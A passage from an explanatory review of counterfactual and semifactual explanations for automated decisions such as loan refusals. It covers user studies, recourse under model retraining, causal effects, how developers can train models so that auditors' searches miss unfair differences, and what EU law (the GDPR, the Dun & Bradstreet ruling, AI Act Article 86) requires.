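Counterfactuals also take effort to process. In one experiment that Delaney and colleagues review, people were slower and less accurate on tasks that involved counterfactuals, and rated these tasks as harder. In another, by Lucic and colleagues, people were better at predicting a model's output from given features than at finding a change that would produce a different output, which is closer to what a refused applicant has to do.

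The largest gains come from some of the weakest experiments. Akula and colleagues reported that people who saw explanations from CoCoX, their method for images, did 30% to 40% better than people who saw none. But their test with experts divided 20 people among ten conditions, so each result for experts came from two people, who judged five pictures each.

### Showing people what the classifier ignores

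Mertes and colleagues tested alterfactuals, which change an input as much as possible in ways that should not matter to the classifier. They randomly assigned 131 people aged 18 to 29 to four groups, which saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both, or no explanation. Each person looked at eight pictures of shoes and predicted whether the classifier would label them as ankle boots or sneakers. The classifier had mislabelled half of the pictures, so people couldn't do well just by recognising the shoes. These are the differences in prediction accuracy:

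| Comparison | Effect size (d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Alterfactuals against no explanation | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Both kinds against no explanation | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Alterfactuals against counterfactuals | 0.51 | 0.042 |
| Both kinds against counterfactuals | 0.69 | 0.006 |

The effect sizes imply that counterfactuals alone had an advantage of only about 0.3 over no explanation, and Mertes and colleagues don't report this as significant. The p-value of 0.042 in the third row would not be significant after correction for the six comparisons that four groups allow. The evidence that alterfactuals are better than no explanation is much stronger. Alterfactuals may help because they show directly that a feature such as colour makes no difference, which a counterfactual leaves open.

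The four groups did equally well at rating which features the classifier used in general. Even people who saw no explanation did well, probably because they already knew how boots differ from sneakers. Mertes and colleagues had identified the relevant features partly with LIME and SHAP, so they can't be sure their answer key was right. By contrast, in an earlier study by the same group, which used an invented classifier with numerical features, alterfactuals helped people identify the relevant features but had little effect on their predictions.

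Satisfaction did not differ either among the three groups that saw explanations. Their average ratings were between 3.54 and 3.65, even though those who saw alterfactuals predicted the classifier better. The experiment used only pictures for which the generated explanations worked. In ordinary use, some generated counterfactuals fail to flip the class, so users would sometimes see a misleading explanation.

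### Which explanations people call useful

Research on semifactuals has mostly measured which explanations people prefer. Kenny and Huang showed 15 people six loan applications, three approved and three refused. Each application came with a semifactual from S-GEN and a counterfactual from DiCE, and participants rated how useful each explanation was from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Semifactual | Counterfactual |
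|---|---|---|
| Approved | 3.60 | 2.33 |
| Refused | 2.60 | 4.53 |

Both differences are large and, with 15 people, statistically significant. They fit S-GEN's premise that semifactuals are most useful to people who got the decision they wanted. A counterfactual tells someone with an approved loan only how they could have lost it. Descriptions of worse outcomes did not help in the alien game either. Kenny and Huang acknowledge that they measured perceived usefulness and did not show that semifactuals lead to better decisions.

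Aryal and Keane ran two studies on which semifactuals people prefer. In each study, a new group of 15 participants read 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two explanations for each scenario. The first study compared plain semifactuals with ISF's informative ones, which also name the feature that keeps the class unchanged. Participants chose the informative version 69% of the time for approved loans and 80% of the time for refused ones.

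The second study used only plain semifactuals and compared those that the ISF method rates as good with those it rates as bad. People chose the good ones 69% of the time for approved loans and 81% for refused ones. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense that a second feature is involved even when the explanation doesn't name it. A simpler possible explanation is that people chose the good semifactuals because these also changed the main feature more, which people could see directly. The result does support the view that people judge semifactuals with larger changes to be better.

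These percentages are not evidence of understanding, because nobody had to predict what the lender would do, and someone can prefer the longer explanation simply because it gives a reason. An experiment could test this by adding a third version that names an irrelevant feature. If people liked that version just as much, their preference would be weak evidence that the reason was right. The first study's statistical test also seems to treat the 240 choices for each type of decision as independent, although they came from only 15 people, so its very small p-values probably overstate the certainty.

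The studies' findings about refusals are compatible. Kenny and Huang's participants gave semifactuals for refused loans a low average rating of 2.6. Aryal and Keane's participants had to choose between two semifactuals, so the 80% result shows that the informative version was better than the plain one. Both versions may still be less useful than a counterfactual.

People's preferences also give reason to doubt the usual measures of a good counterfactual. Förster and colleagues found that people preferred counterfactuals that changed two or three features over those that changed only one, although most methods treat fewer changes as better. In another of their studies, people rated counterfactuals from a newer method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from an optimisation method based on Wachter and colleagues' objective.

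### How people draw a counterfactual

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals and compared them with those made by four algorithms. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on drawings of five kinds of object, then selected images that the classifiers had mislabelled. Participants used a simple drawing program to add or erase parts of an image so that the classifier would label it correctly. In the main experiment, 42 computer science students each edited 50 digits. Another five people each edited 30 drawings in a pilot study.

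People made much larger changes than three of the four algorithms did. When the classifier labelled a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels in ways that were hard to see. Half of the students editing digits were told to make the smallest possible change, and they changed less than the other students but still more than those three algorithms did. The fourth algorithm, REVISE, made changes at least as large as people's, but on the drawings it often produced no counterfactual.

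The classifier was also more confident that people's versions belonged to the correct class. To measure this, Delaney and colleagues ran it many times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged its confidence:

| Source of the counterfactual | Digits | Drawings |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 71% |
| VLK (aims for typical members of the class) | 66% | 31% |
| Original objective | 62% | 34% |
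| CEM (keeps the image realistic) | 59% | 19% |
| REVISE | 33% | 16% |

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals close to a typical member of the foil class over ones near the decision boundary. The pictures clearly differ, but this conclusion goes too far because the students and the algorithms had different tasks. An algorithm designed to stop soon after the class flips will produce images that the classifier labels with low confidence. The students had to help the program get the label right and didn't know where its boundary lay, so it made sense to draw an unmistakable 5. Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the human versions of each image before comparing them with the algorithms' versions, and averaging tends to remove individual quirks and produce a more typical image.

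Above all, the participants made counterfactuals but didn't learn from them. A helicopter with new rotor blades shows what people look for in a helicopter, but the classifier may have needed only a few extra pixels. People who see the new blades will understand the edit at once but may overestimate how much has to change, while those who see the version with extra pixels may not notice any change. The results of the alien game favoured close counterfactuals, but its players could read every change as a number of leaves. For images, a direct test would show people both kinds of edit and then compare how well they predict the classifier's labels for new pictures.

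## Can a person affected by a decision rely on the answer?

A person can understand a counterfactual and still lose out by relying on it. The risk depends largely on whether they accept the decision and want a better one next time (recourse) or believe it was wrong and want to challenge it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that these aims call for different counterfactuals. Recourse requires features that the person can change, such as the size of a loan. A challenge often depends on features that the person can't easily change and the decision maker shouldn't use, such as race. The person challenging a decision is also asking an opponent for evidence, while someone seeking recourse trusts the decision maker's answer.

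### Many true answers, and one side chooses

The imaginary lender would have approved the refused applicant (income 40, credit score 500, loan 70) with an income of 87.5, a credit score of 690 or a loan of 32. It would also have approved many combinations of smaller changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a type of counterfactual that always exists, but there can be very many of them, especially when features have many possible values.

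Since all these answers are true, the lender can pick the one that suits it. It can mention only the loan size if it prefers to make small loans, or only the income if it earns more from large ones. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) argues that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power. Even a well-meaning lender has to guess which change would be easiest for the applicant. Changing a feature can also affect other parts of the applicant's life. For instance, a parent who works longer hours to raise their income may have nobody to collect the children.

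The choice of answer matters even more when someone challenges a decision. Huang and Grote consider a hiring model that would still reject a woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but would interview a white man with the same record. Only changing both characteristics together reveals the discrimination. With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to check, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten. An employer could instead tell her, truthfully, that another year of experience would have got her an interview. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this kind of selection "explanation hacking".

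Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people a varied set of counterfactuals. This helps with recourse, but the decision maker still chooses the set. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of changes themselves. This is better for someone challenging a decision, because they can test changes that the decision maker would rather not mention.

The main obstacle is secrecy, because explanations can reveal the model. The lender's decision boundary is flat, so three points determine it. An applicant who knows it is flat and learns the exact income, credit score and loan amount that would each have been enough on its own can work out every other decision the lender would make. Such explanations would reveal much less about a neural network, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* describes a general tension between making explanations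 useful and keeping the model hidden.

### When the lender retrains its model

Suppose the applicant spends two years raising their income to 87.5 and applies again. If the lender has since retrained its model and the weight on income has dropped from 0.04 to 0.038, the new score is −0.175 and the lender refuses again, even though the original answer was true of the old model.

This can happen even when the new data are not very different. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that arbitrary choices during training, such as the random seed, can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals.

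A search can allow for this by requiring the counterfactual to work for a whole range of models:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) ≥ t for every model in the range

Suppose each of the four numbers in the lender's formula could move by up to 5% in either direction. In the worst case for the applicant, the weights on income and credit score fall while the weight on the loan and the constant rise:

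| Single change | Enough for today's formula | Enough for every formula in the range |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 87.5 | 109.9 |
| Credit score | 690 | 780 |
| Loan | 32 | 19.4 |

The safer answer raises the necessary increase in income from 47.5 to 69.9, almost half as much again, to guard against shifts of only 5%. It does not protect against larger changes, such as a new lending policy. A lender could instead promise to honour its original answer for a fixed period. The applicant would then not need the larger increase, but the lender would have to approve some people whom its new model rates as bad risks.

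Some changes are especially likely to stop working because they affect only the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues describe recourse as changing the true state of affairs as well, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower repays it. In the German credit example, giving up a telephone changes only the decision. If many applicants did this, the link between telephones and repayment would weaken, and giving one up would probably no longer help an applicant once the model was retrained.

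### Changes that bring other changes

A counterfactual changes some numbers in a record and leaves the rest alone, but people can seldom do this in their lives. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore distinguish between the profile that would have got the loan and the actions that would have led to that profile. Finding the profile is the familiar search for the nearest input that flips the class. Finding the actions is a different problem:

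minimise cost(a) subject to f(x_a) ≠ f(x)

Here a is an action, and x_a is the person's record after the action has had all its effects, including those on other features. Calculating x_a requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on the others.

Suppose the refused applicant gets a raise in their current job. Bills become easier to pay on time, and their credit score rises by 2 points for every extra thousand of income. Each extra thousand then adds 0.04 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.06 to the lender's score, so the applicant needs 1.9 / 0.06 = 31.7 thousand more in income. Now suppose the applicant can earn more only by moving to another city for a new job, and that missing bills during the move lowers their credit score by 60 points. They then have to make up 1.9 + 0.6 = 2.5 on the lender's score, which takes 2.5 / 0.04 = 62.5 thousand more in income.

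| How income rises | Effect on credit score | Income needed for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary counterfactual | none | 87.5 |
| Raise in the current job | 2 points more per extra thousand | 71.7 |
| New job in another city | 60 points less | 102.5 |

The ordinary counterfactual gives an income target that is higher than someone who gets a raise would need, but too low for someone who moves. A person who moved and reached an income of exactly 87.5 would score −0.6 and be refused again.

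The causal approach gives better advice if the equations are right, but Karimi and colleagues note that observational data alone can't establish them. A lender may see in its files that people with higher incomes have better credit scores, but not know whether a raise would improve a particular applicant's score. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than fifty methods and found that most looked for profiles rather than actions. If nobody knows the causal effects, the lender can at least say that its answer assumes everything else stays the same.

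### Models trained to look fair

A developer can also train a model to produce misleading counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows how to make counterfactuals appear to require similar changes from different groups, although some groups could be approved with much smaller changes. Suppose an auditor's search finds that applicants from two groups would be approved at an income of about 87.5. If the model would also approve members of one group at 60, the auditor's answers are true for both groups but don't reveal this difference.

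The manipulation exploits gradient descent's tendency to settle in local minima, which means that a slight change to the starting record can lead the search to a very different answer. The model's developer can therefore arrange for a search from the original record to miss an easier change that would alter the decision, while a search from a slightly different record finds it. The manipulation worked against four common methods, including Wachter and colleagues' original objective and DiCE.

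An auditor can therefore look for manipulation by restarting the search from many slightly altered copies of each record, or by using a method that the developer didn't prepare for. But the manipulation may also work against other methods, and a few restarts can miss a well-hidden counterfactual. A search guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual would be more reliable, and *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* calls for such guarantees. They are easy to provide for a formula like the lender's, but no known fast method can provide them for every neural network. Finding a small change that reverses the decision for one group is good evidence of unfairness, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of fairness.

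### True semifactuals that discourage a challenge

A decision maker can discourage someone from making a justified challenge without saying anything false. Suppose the applicant really earns 80 and has a credit score of 540, but the lender's file wrongly gives 40 and 500. The applicant notices the wrong income and complains. The lender replies, "Even if you earned 80, we would still refuse." This is true, because correcting the income alone raises the model's score only to −0.3. The applicant gives up and never learns about the wrong credit score. If both errors were corrected, the model's score would be 0.1 and the lender would approve.

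Sometimes neither of two changes would alter a decision alone, but both together would, as in Huang and Grote's hiring example. The employer could truthfully tell the woman that it would have rejected her even if she were white, and that it would have rejected her even if she were a man. Together these statements sound like proof that neither race nor sex mattered, when both did.

Semifactuals suit this use well because they can make a factor seem less important, as in the experiment with the injured runner. An applicant who receives a counterfactual at least learns that a different result was possible.

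The lender could reply that its answer saves people from pointless appeals, since correcting the income would change nothing if it were the only error. This is a fair defence if the lender also shows the applicant the rest of the data it used, because they could then spot the wrong credit score. A semifactual can also support a challenge. If a lender says it would have refused an applicant even if they had repaid every debt on time, the applicant has good reason to ask what the decision was based on.

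### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her indicated very good credit, which contradicted that assessment.

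The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step will do. Its main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

The Court said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This gives counterfactuals some legal support, but it doesn't require them or establish that one is always enough. People must also be able to understand which of their data the system used. An applicant who is told "If you had earned more, we would have approved you" still doesn't know whether the lender also used their address.

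A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by citing a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to protect to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. This partly addresses the concern about secrecy, since a court could examine the model without revealing it to every applicant.

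Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask the organisation using an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article's text, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces, doesn't mention counterfactuals.

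Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, did not change the article or its date. However, it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far people can use the right before then. Even after that date, the Act will generally cover high-risk systems that were already in use only if their design changes significantly, with separate rules for public authorities.

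Loan applicants may have a more direct route to an explanation under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that the directive gives consumers a right to an explanation and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. The GDPR right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

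### Can people detect a wrong decision?

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals can do this. They count a decision as wrong if it differs from what the decision maker's own standards would warrant given the person's true features, and they prove what an explanation can show about such errors.

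One argument starts from the intuition that similar people should get the same decision. The lender refuses the applicant at an income of 87.4 and approves at 87.5. If these two cases deserve the same decision, one of the lender's decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether it is the refusal or the approval. The intuition can also be mistaken, since a lender has a good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. Freiesleben and colleagues show that LIME and anchors don't establish that the decision was wrong either.

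They recommend other kinds of evidence, such as disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 approve. Either the 60 or the 40 must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This is a good reason for a review, but it doesn't mean that the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If refusing is right, the 40 approving models are wrong, and the lender's own model, which refused the applicant, is not among them.

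Incorrect data provide a stronger reason to reverse a decision. If the applicant can prove that they earn 80 and have a credit score of 540, and the lender's model approves that record, the lender can uphold the refusal only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data held about them and test other values. The corrected record is also a counterfactual, so their argument is against relying on the nearest counterfactual. The true record can be very different from the one on file, so a search for the smallest change may not find it.

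Some evidence is outside the model. For example, a student flagged for cheating by a classifier may have early drafts that show they wrote the essay. If drafts are not among the classifier's features, no change to its inputs can reveal this.

Huang and Grote are more optimistic about cases of discrimination. If a job applicant can show that the employer would have interviewed them if they had been white, with everything else the same, they have grounds to demand a review. This is compatible with Freiesleben and colleagues' result, because the applicant is objecting to the employer's use of race, whether or not the prediction was accurate. Huang and Grote also require only enough evidence to trigger a review, which is less than it takes to overturn a decision.

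A person challenging a decision often needs more than a counterfactual. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled jobs after taking personality tests. His challenge to the rejections depended on the counterfactual that better test results would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had affected the results and had little bearing on the work.

These arguments are philosophical and mathematical, so they show what an explanation could prove but not how often people would notice a mistake. In the diabetes experiment, people followed wrong advice even when they saw counterfactuals, which suggests many would miss errors that the evidence could reveal.

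A person who finds an error still has to get the decision maker to respond. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research on dozens of real disputes over AI systems, in which operators might deny responsibility, withhold information or delay the process. Letting applicants test their own changes would make it harder to withhold information, but an unwilling lender will act on the results only if a court or regulator can compel it.
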